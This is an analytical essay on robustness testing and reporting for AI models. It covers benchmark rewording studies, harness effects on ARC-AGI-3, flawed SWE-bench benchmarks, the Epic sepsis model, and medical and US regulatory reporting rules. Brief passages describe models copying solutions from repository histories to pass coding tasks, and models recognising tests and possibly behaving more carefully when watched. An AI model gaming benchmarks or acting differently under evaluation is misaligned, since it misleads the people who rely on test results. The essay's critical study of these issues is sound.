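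$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between questions, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average variance between versions of the same question. The share $V_{\text{prompt}}/\operatorname{Var}(Y)$ is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. The measured share was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of this share may be randomness that would also appear between two runs of the identical question. Like effective robustness, the share is misleading without the accuracy score.

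#### Do the rankings survive?

A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. By contrast, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the order of 34 models stayed largely the same when questions were reworded, although few of them kept a stable accuracy. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the 63% counts any change of order, even between two nearly equal models, and the other test did not include padding, which changed the rankings most. Small changes of order still matter to a buyer choosing among similar models, as they did with the satellite encoders.

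Rewording questions can cause errors even when it has little effect on average accuracy. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) counts how often at least one of five rewordings turns a right answer into a wrong one. Stronger models made fewer errors on a single rewording, but some questions still produced an error on at least one of the five. This is partly because five rewordings give a model more chances to fail. If each has an independent 3% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 14%. The measure also includes only questions that the model originally answered correctly, so it misses cases where rewording turns a wrong answer into a right one.

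#### A medical test with a missing answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested six models on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. They took 100 questions and replaced the correct option ("Reassurance" in their published example) with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the altered questions and found 68 that had no other acceptable answer. Each model received both versions of those 68, with a prompt to reason step by step.

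| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 (2.7 to 18.9) |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 (10.8 to 29.7) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 (27.0 to 51.4) |

The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 points, though the article's text and table don't match on which model lost how much. The intervals may also come from a slightly different set of questions, because all their end points are multiples of 1/74 although the test had 68 questions. Even so, drops of 25 points or more are far too large to be sampling error.

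The altered version is harder, because recognising the best treatment in a list is easier than rejecting every option and trusting that something better exists. Human doctors might also do worse on it, so Bedi and colleagues go too far in arguing that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions because the medicine hasn't changed. The study didn't test any doctors on the altered version, so it can't show how much of the drop is due to a harder question and how much to reliance on familiar patterns. Comparing the models is more informative, because all of them faced the same extra difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason before answering, had the smallest drops.

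#### Whether the drop persists

Models from the second half of 2025 still lost accuracy when questions contained typing errors, though the best lost only a few points. The large drops on the medical test came from models tested in March and April 2025. The reasoning models among them did best, so later ones may well do better still, but that is a guess until someone repeats the test. Neither experiment included GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Developers replace models faster than outside researchers publish tests of them, which is one of the better reasons to ask developers for these results at release.

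### The same model in a different test setup

Testers run a language model inside a harness, which is software that presents the task, stores earlier steps and passes on the model's answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published scores for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

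| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

One could therefore truthfully report anything from 17.5% to 99.9% for the same model on the same games. Such figures easily mislead readers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%.

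OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this harness and 38.3% with two settings changed. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest messages when the history grew long, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI argues that a test should use the same settings as its own products. ARC Prize wants the same minimal interface for every company's model so that the scores are comparable.

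Both scores are reasonable, but for different users. The score with OpenAI's settings is more relevant to someone who uses ChatGPT. A company that writes its own software around the model might get something closer to the Standard result, and for that company the gap between the two scores is a robustness finding. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, and a reporting rule could require the same, though this would roughly double the number of runs.

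The problem also exists for simple questions. HELM's researchers cite scores ranging from 30% to 80% for the same model and task, depending on how the prompt presented a few worked examples. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that developers' scores on MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects, were not comparable because developers used non-standard prompts. The centre responded by running every model with the same simple prompts and publishing all the prompts.

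### Named benchmarks go out of date

A rule is easiest to enforce if it names a benchmark, but the history of SWE-bench Verified suggests that the rule would soon need to name a different one. The benchmark consists of 500 real software faults for a model to repair. OpenAI published it in August 2024 after three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. Developers came to report scores on it routinely when they released models.

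OpenAI stopped using it 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test accepted only solutions that created a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure progress.

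The audit also looked for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's problems. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem text for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in how people measure them, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

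OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the center's public dashboard would use it. That benchmark lasted even less time. By July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, models must have been passing some broken ones. Overly lax tests that accept incomplete repairs could explain part of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

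A law that named SWE-bench Verified in 2024 would therefore have been requiring a discredited score by early 2026, and an amendment that followed OpenAI's advice would have been obsolete within months. The same problem arose more slowly with HELM, which lost its robustness scores after a year and whose software entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. These cases are reasons not to name a benchmark in a statute, but a law could still reasonably require tests for, say, typing errors and unfamiliar dialects, if some body has the authority and the money to replace the questions.

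### Training on the test and recognising it

A developer who knows which test a regulator will use can train on it. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) examines small models built to cheat on HELM's leaderboard. It concludes that high scores on open benchmarks often reflect memorised test questions, although deliberate cheating shows only that this is possible, not how common it is. The SWE-bench audit suggests that models can also be exposed to test material without any intention to cheat, because benchmarks and their solutions circulate on the public web.

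Altered questions are a partial defence against memorisation, but they make a drop in score harder to interpret. If a model scores 90% on the originals and 80% on reworded versions, it may be fragile, or memorisation may have inflated the 90%. The 80% is more useful to a buyer in either case, which is another reason to report both scores. Evidence that memorisation explains the drops is weak so far. In the study of 34 models, more models tended to do worse on rewordings of older benchmarks, which they have had more chances to see, but the correlation was only −0.33 and not statistically significant.

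A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the particular question, because exam questions and staged scenarios often look different from ordinary requests. In an incidental example from OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2's written reasoning about a programming task included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior." Recognising a test may not change how a model behaves, but if it does, the test results are poor evidence of how the model will behave in use.

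How much this undermines a robustness report depends on what the test measures. A model that can't read a misspelled drug name will fail whether or not it recognises the test, so a low score remains informative. High scores are more doubtful, particularly for conduct such as following safety rules or admitting uncertainty, because a model could behave more carefully when it detects a test. More realistic tests reduce this difference, and checks after release can show whether the reported behaviour persists in real use, but neither can prove that a model never distinguishes tests from real use. A report can at least state how closely its test resembled real use, so that readers don't mistake test results for observations of the model with customers.

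### What broad evaluation costs

The cost of testing depends mainly on whether the model answers short questions or works through long tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models as agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives typical costs for a single agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks, and *EarlyEval* (2026) gives them for software tasks.

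| Evaluation | What it covered | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, HELM | 30 models, 42 scenarios | $38,001 in fees and about 19,500 GPU-hours |
| Romanou and colleagues | The six open models, original and altered questions | About 300 GPU-hours |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Nine models, nine benchmarks, 21,730 agent runs | About $40,000 |
| *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* | One agent, eight benchmarks | Median of roughly $800 |
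| *EarlyEval* | One pass over SWE-bench Multimodal | Over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models |
| ARC Prize | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, one setting | $17,332 to $49,791 |

A GPU-hour is an hour's use of one of the processors that run AI models. If a GPU-hour costs $3 to rent, the altered-question tests on the six open models cost about $900, which almost any organisation able to train a language model could afford.

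Agents are more expensive to test. Suppose a rule required the eight benchmarks in their original form and in ten altered versions, with five repeats of each to measure random variation. At $800 a pass, this would cost $44,000 for one agent. A large developer could easily afford this, but a university group could do it only for a few models, and a small company that adapts someone else's model might not do it at all. ARC Prize's tests of Astra on one benchmark, at six effort levels in two harnesses, cost about $358,000 in total. If outsiders can't afford to repeat such tests, the developer's own figures will often go unchecked.

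Some methods for evaluating agents take less computation. *EarlyEval* predicts from the first part of an agent's run whether it will succeed, and stops the run early. Other methods run only the most informative tasks. Tests on agents left out of the development data suggest that these methods preserve scores and rankings fairly well. But they rely on data from past agents, so their predictions could fail for an agent that works in a new way, which would be a distribution shift in the evaluation itself.

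Fees also exclude the human work. Before SWE-bench Verified was published, experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems three times, for a total of about 5,100 reviews, and the later audit added at least 828. The benchmark was usable for 18 months. No small developer could maintain a benchmark on that scale, which is another reason for a public body to do it.

### Private questions, generated variants and fixed protocols

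Keeping the questions secret is the most direct protection against training on the test. OpenAI now calls for more privately written benchmarks, and cites one of its own, GDPVal, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. But secrecy makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could inspect the public SWE-bench tasks, whereas a regulator might use a secret test with 30% broken questions to approve models for years before anyone noticed. An independent auditor with access to the questions would help. A secret test also becomes less secure each time it is used on a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the questions must be sent there. The holder of the test needs either an enforceable promise that the developer will not keep the questions or new questions for every round.

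Generated variants are easier to renew. A template can produce thousands of versions of the paracetamol question with different weights, and a program can add typing errors to any text. Such tests can be public without giving away the exact questions. But they cover only the changes someone has programmed, and a developer can train on those too. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that training on reworded questions made small models about as consistent as much larger ones. A rule should encourage that improvement if it carries over to what real users write. But the models may have learned only the style of the rewordings, which would make the score misleading, and checking this would require questions from actual users.

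Some variants also need more checking than others. Typing errors almost never change the right answer, but the clinician rejected 32 of the 100 altered medical questions. Mandatory tests for medical products would either need funding for expert review or have to be limited to superficial changes.

A fixed protocol would specify the prompt, harness, number of repeats and scoring, so that developers could not choose whichever setup gave the best result. But it would suit some models better than others. HELM Lite used one set of instructions for all chat models and marked right answers wrong if they came in the wrong format. GPT-4 Turbo scored below the older GPT-4 for this reason. Liang and colleagues defend the strictness because a program reading the answer needs the correct format, even if a person would not. The penalty would be irrelevant for the pharmacy chatbot, whose answers go to people.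 All models can therefore share a protocol only within a type of use, and somebody must revise it as products change, as ARC Prize did when it added the second harness.

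## The Epic sepsis model and medicine's reporting guidelines

Medical journals have asked authors to follow reporting rules since the 1990s, so medicine has a long record of what such rules achieve. It also has a well-documented case of a prediction tool, the Epic sepsis model, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before outsiders had properly tested it. The first version was a logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted risk factors. The tool is not a foundation model and had only one task, so a robustness report on it should have been fairly easy to write.

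### What the first large outside test found

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis warning model built into its product. The model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 from a patient's record every 15 to 20 minutes. Staff receive an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic said 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model.

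Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, in 2018 and 2019. Michigan had not supplied any of the development data, so the validation was fully external. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The table shows the results at an alert threshold of 6, which is within the range Epic recommends.

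| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of those alerts were correct. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to many of the patients whose sepsis it detected. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received them in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

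Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

### How much of the failure was distribution shift

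Most of the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 at a new hospital probably had a cause other than distribution shift, although it looks like a typical effect of it. Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor.

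Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 9:00 and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model reads the new orders at 9:15 and raises its score. At noon the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that counts every score before noon would credit the model with a warning nearly three hours early, although the doctor learned nothing from it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage. They measured its effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan by changing only which scores counted.

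| Scores that count | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

All three rows are for the same model at the same hospital, so a change of hospital can't explain the differences. With the most generous choice of scores, the model did better at Michigan than Epic had claimed for it elsewhere. With only the scores from before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis, it did slightly worse than guessing. Some of the decline is because the task is harder early in a stay, when a record contains less information, but a model meant to give early warning has to work with such records.

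Separate evidence indicates that distribution shift mattered too. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model caught only 14.7% of cases in two Houston emergency departments, with a median lead time of zero minutes.

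The COVID-19 pandemic caused a distribution shift over time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, so the increase is evidence of a changed workload rather than of a less accurate model. More of the alerts may have been justified, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

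No study cleanly separates the effects of the two causes, because none made the two-model comparison that Koh and colleagues recommend. Still, the Michigan results show that a shift test can be inadequate. Epic could have tested its model at 50 hospitals and reported every result honestly, and the model might still have appeared accurate at most of them if Epic had used its own definition of sepsis and counted scores from after treatment began. A mandate that required testing at new hospitals but let the developer choose the outcome and the timing could have missed the main problem.

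### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It replaced the regression with an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals could tune it on their own past patients. It also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic points out in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that this definition did not exist when the company developed the first model.

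Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. For each system, they found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
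| AUROC before clinicians' first response | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second row suggests that Epic largely fixed the leakage, since the scores hardly fall when only predictions made before the clinicians' first response count. The new version also beat the old one at every site, with the old one's AUROC ranging from 0.65 to 0.84. But every site had tuned the new version before using it, so the improvement could come from local tuning, the new definition, the new algorithm or all three. Nobody knows how the untuned model would perform.

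The last row excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if a blood count is not yet available. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If those cases counted as missed, as a patient would experience them, the same threshold would catch about 42% of cases instead of 60%.

Differences between the sites also do not directly reflect differences in skill. The typical encounter lasted about five hours at MetroHealth and 22 at Michigan, which suggests that MetroHealth saw many more patients who soon went home. These patients are easy to distinguish from those with sepsis, so including them raises the AUROC. This effect can be large. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC at Mass General Brigham, a health system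 in Boston, of 0.89 for all patients and 0.75 for those admitted to hospital from the emergency department.

In the same study, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending only on which of three recognised definitions of sepsis the researchers applied. The unit of analysis can matter even more. The 2026 preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC for the new version of 0.86 when each patient counts once and 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. The second number is more relevant to a nurse who wants to know whether today's alert is right.

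Even a standard definition of sepsis may not be a useful one for training a model. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model trained to predict Sepsis-3 onset can therefore give a warning before onset that still comes after a doctor would have started treatment.

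The "task" entry in a robustness report therefore has to include the exact definition of the outcome, the time at which a prediction counts, and the patients left out. Otherwise, a developer could choose among the numbers above and report almost anything from 0.62 to 0.94 for the same version of the model.

Publishing the bad results seems to have influenced Epic more than its customers. The company revised the model after the 2021 study, addressing several of the published criticisms. But Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Hospitals may have had practical reasons to wait, such as the work of local tuning. Even so, a mandate that relies on buyers to react to published scores is likely to work slowly.

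### How a medical reporting guideline works

To make a guideline, researchers, statisticians and journal editors review the literature and draft a list of items that every paper of a certain kind should report. Experts then score the items in a Delphi survey, which has several rounds and is usually anonymous. They settle the remaining disagreements at a meeting and publish a checklist with explanations. The EQUATOR Network, an international clearing house, lists the guideline, and journals ask authors to submit a completed checklist showing where each item appears in the paper.

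TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2024, is the checklist for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. It replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist and has 27 main items, several of which would help a reader judge distribution shift.

| What authors should report | What it means for the sepsis model |
|---|---|
| Sources of the development data and the evaluation data, and how representative they are | Epic used three organisations that it has not named; the 2021 test used Michigan |
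| Number and location of centres, and dates | One academic centre, 2018–2019 |
| Differences between the two datasets in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors | Epic and Michigan defined sepsis and its onset differently |
| A comparison of the two datasets' patients on important variables | Difficult for outsiders while the development data are secret |
| Performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | Age, sex, race and ethnicity in the 2026 study |
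| Variation in performance between hospitals or other clusters, if the authors examined it | AUROC from 0.82 to 0.92 in the 2026 study |

The third item is probably the most valuable here, because a reader who knew about the two definitions would not have attributed the whole drop to a failure to generalise. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI in 2026, as did Dutta and colleagues, and both papers state their definitions, exclusions and subgroups in detail. Careful researchers might well have reported these details without a checklist, though.

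Related guidelines cover other kinds of study. CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials of treatments or procedures that involve AI. Authors following it state, for example, which version of the AI they tested and how they handled errors. STARD-AI covers studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition. TRIPOD-LLM adapts TRIPOD+AI to studies that develop, adapt or evaluate large language models in health care.

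### Reporting a test and running one

Most of these guidelines require authors to report what they did, but not to test a model anywhere new. TRIPOD+AI applies to papers that only develop a model as well as to papers that evaluate one. A team that built a model at one hospital and tested it on other patients from that hospital can complete every applicable item. The item on variation between hospitals applies only "if examined".

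This is a sensible choice for a journal, because early research on one hospital's patients can be worth publishing and a small team may have no access to anyone else's records. If journals refused all such papers, readers would lose the findings and might never learn the model existed. Readers of a research paper can also wait for more evidence before using the model.

The choice has a visible drawback. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models developed using supervised machine learning techniques* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 152 studies that had developed medical prediction models and found that only 19 included an external validation of their model in the same paper. If the other 133 had been reported perfectly, readers would have known that an external test was missing, which is useful, but they still would not have had the result.

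The guidelines also bind only people who want to publish in a journal. Epic described its model's performance in an information sheet for customers, which no journal editor could hold to a checklist. Federal disclosure rules for clinical software later covered such documents. Michigan's researchers could supply some of the missing evidence because their hospital had bought the product. As the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains, the scores were already in the hospital's records, and the team only had to retrieve and analyse them. Outside researchers could not do this for a model whose customers keep no such records or have agreed not to publish them.

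#### A robustness item that allows no test

*ELEVATE-GenAI* is closer to foundation models than TRIPOD+AI is, and robustness is one of the ten domains in its checklist. Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues (2025) wrote it for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research. People in this field use language models to screen abstracts for literature reviews, for example, or to program a model of a drug's cost-effectiveness.

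Under that item, authors should say whether they tested robustness to typing errors, ambiguous phrasing and small changes to a prompt, and describe how results varied. This is the narrow kind of robustness that HELM measured. New populations and settings fall under a separate domain on reproducibility and generalisability. If authors ran no robustness test, they should say so and explain why it was not applicable.

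The exemption is reasonable for some studies. If a program sends a language model the same instructions each time, users' typing errors are irrelevant. An explanation also gives a peer reviewer something specific to challenge. But the rest of the input can still change. The program could receive abstracts from a new medical field or in another language, so authors who consider only the instructions could claim the exemption too easily.

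An optional scoring system makes the problem worse. Each of the ten domains gets 3 points if the authors report it clearly or mark it "not applicable", 2 if their report is ambiguous and 1 if they omit it. A team that tests robustness but describes the test poorly therefore scores lower on that domain than a team that runs no test and declares the domain irrelevant. A team that marked all ten domains "not applicable" would get the full 30 points.

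Fleurence and colleagues say that the score is optional and measures how complete the reporting is, not how rigorous the study is. They present the checklist as an early version, to be followed by a Delphi survey. They applied it to two published studies, both of which had tested robustness by varying prompts. The test on GPT-4 showed that the model did poorly on overly complex calculations, so the robustness item can bring out useful information when a test exists. A regulator who copied the item would need to list acceptable reasons for not testing and name someone to judge them.

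### Whether authors follow the guidelines

Authors often leave out items in reporting guidelines. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* (Heus et al., 2018) examined 146 papers from 2014, just before TRIPOD appeared, and found that the median paper reported 44% of TRIPOD's items. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro et al., 2022) found a median of 38.7% in 152 papers from 2018 and 2019, at least three years after TRIPOD appeared.

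These samples cover different kinds of model, so they don't show that reporting got worse. *TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi et al., 2020) made a closer comparison, using papers from leading general medical journals before and after the guideline. The share of items reported rose from 74% to 76%, with a 95% interval for the change of −4 to +7 percentage points. With only 70 papers, the study could have missed a small improvement, but not a large one.

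CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials, dates from 1996 and has much wider support from journals. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials published in medical journals?* (Turner and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Papers in journals that endorsed CONSORT did better on 25 of 27 measures of reporting than those in other journals, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. One of these was large, with papers in endorsing journals about 1.8 times as likely to explain how the researchers had concealed which treatment the next patient would get. Endorsing journals may also attract more careful authors, so endorsement itself could account for less of the difference than it appears to.

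A journal can "endorse" a reporting guideline with as little as a sentence in its instructions to authors. *Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts in high impact medical journals* (Hopewell et al., 2012) compared such endorsement with active enforcement in five leading journals, before and after the publication of a CONSORT checklist for abstracts. In the two journals whose editors enforced the checklist, abstracts came to report 53% more items than expected from the earlier trend. The other three showed no comparable improvement. Five journals is a small sample, but the study followed each one over time, so a lasting difference in the quality of their authors can't explain the result.

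The Hopewell study is encouraging for robustness reporting because the effective measure took little effort. Editors can return a paper that lacks a worst-group score or a description of the test hospitals, and authors who want to publish will usually add them. Machine-learning conferences that have checklists could do the same. Returning papers works because authors already have the missing information or can quickly produce it. An external test at a second hospital would take months of work, and authors asked for one might go to another journal.

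### A legal duty to publish trial results

American law offers evidence on the effects of compulsory disclosure. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of many drug and medical device trials to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, generally within a year of completing the trial. It allows fines of up to $10,000 a day for continuing violations, before adjustment for inflation.

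| | Anderson and colleagues (2015) | DeVito and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 13,327, completed or stopped from 2008 to 2012 | 4,209, with results due from 2018 to 2019 |
| Results within a year | 13.4% | 40.9% |
| Results at any time before the count | 38.3% | 63.8% |

The earlier study is *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, and the later one is *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*. The rise in reporting between them is only approximate, because they selected trials differently and some sponsors in the earlier study may have had a legal right to delay. A regulation that took effect in January 2017, between the two studies, clarified which trials the law covered. More than a third of the trials in the later study still had no results on the register.

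The government barely enforced the law in this period. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre noted that it had not fined anyone by the time of their study. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance, to Acceleron Pharma, in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. Because nobody had been fined, the figures can't show what regular fines would achieve. They do show that a clear duty can get many results reported without fines, but that a large minority of sponsors will ignore it if they face no consequences. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors, perhaps because they have staff who handle regulatory deadlines. If the same held for AI, small developers and academic groups would need help as well as penalties.

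This law requires sponsors to register a trial near its start, so anyone can later look for registered trials with no results. Outsiders counted the violations this way. A robustness mandate would need something similar, such as a public entry for each covered release that lists the required tests before the developer runs them. Without one, nobody could tell whether a developer had hidden a bad score or had no score to report.

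However, the comparison with drugs fails because the FDA will generally not approve a new drug without trials, while a developer of a general-purpose model usually has no equivalent duty to test it on a new population. The 2007 law only has to make drug sponsors publish results that already exist. If a legislature copied only that publication rule, model developers could comply by running fewer tests.

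## American rules on clinical software and AI medical devices

From January 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, required developers of certified health record software to disclose information about predictive tools such as Epic's sepsis model under a rule called HTI-1. In October 2026, ONC repealed these disclosure duties through another rule, HTI-5, effective December 28. The FDA has a stronger power, because it can keep an AI medical device off the market. But whether a product is regulated as a device depends on its intended use, and a general-purpose model may not have one.

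### Disclosure as a condition of certification

ONC runs a certification program for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors have a financial reason to insist on it. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that those who treat Medicare patients need certified software to take part in a federal program that raises their payments and protects them from cuts. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). A developer that lost its certification would lose most of this market, so a disclosure duty attached to certification is effectively mandatory.

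HTI-1, which HHS finalised in December 2023, applied to any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that this definition doesn't depend on the tool's level of risk or intended use. It would cover both a regression model that predicts sepsis and a language model that recommends treatments, so regulators did not have to decide what a foundation model is for before applying the rule.

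The developer had to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool in its product. They included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, and how the developer maintained it. Several others in the criterion (ONC, *Decision support interventions*, 2025) concern distribution shift.

| Subject | What the developer had to describe | Could the entry say "not available"? |
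|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which patients it included and excluded, how representative they were, and how relevant the data were to the intended setting | No |
| Performance in data from the same source | Measures of validity and fairness | No |
| External validation | Where else someone had tested the tool, who did it, which patients the data represented, and how the test worked | Yes |
| Performance in data from a different source | Measures of validity and fairness | Yes |
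| Performance at the customer's own site | Measures of validity and fairness in local data | Yes |
| Monitoring | How, and how often, someone checks validity and fairness over time | No |

HTI-1 imposed a duty to report, but it set no pass mark and did not require testing on new patients. As the last column shows, if a developer had tested a tool only at the hospital that supplied the training data, the software just had to indicate that external results were unavailable.

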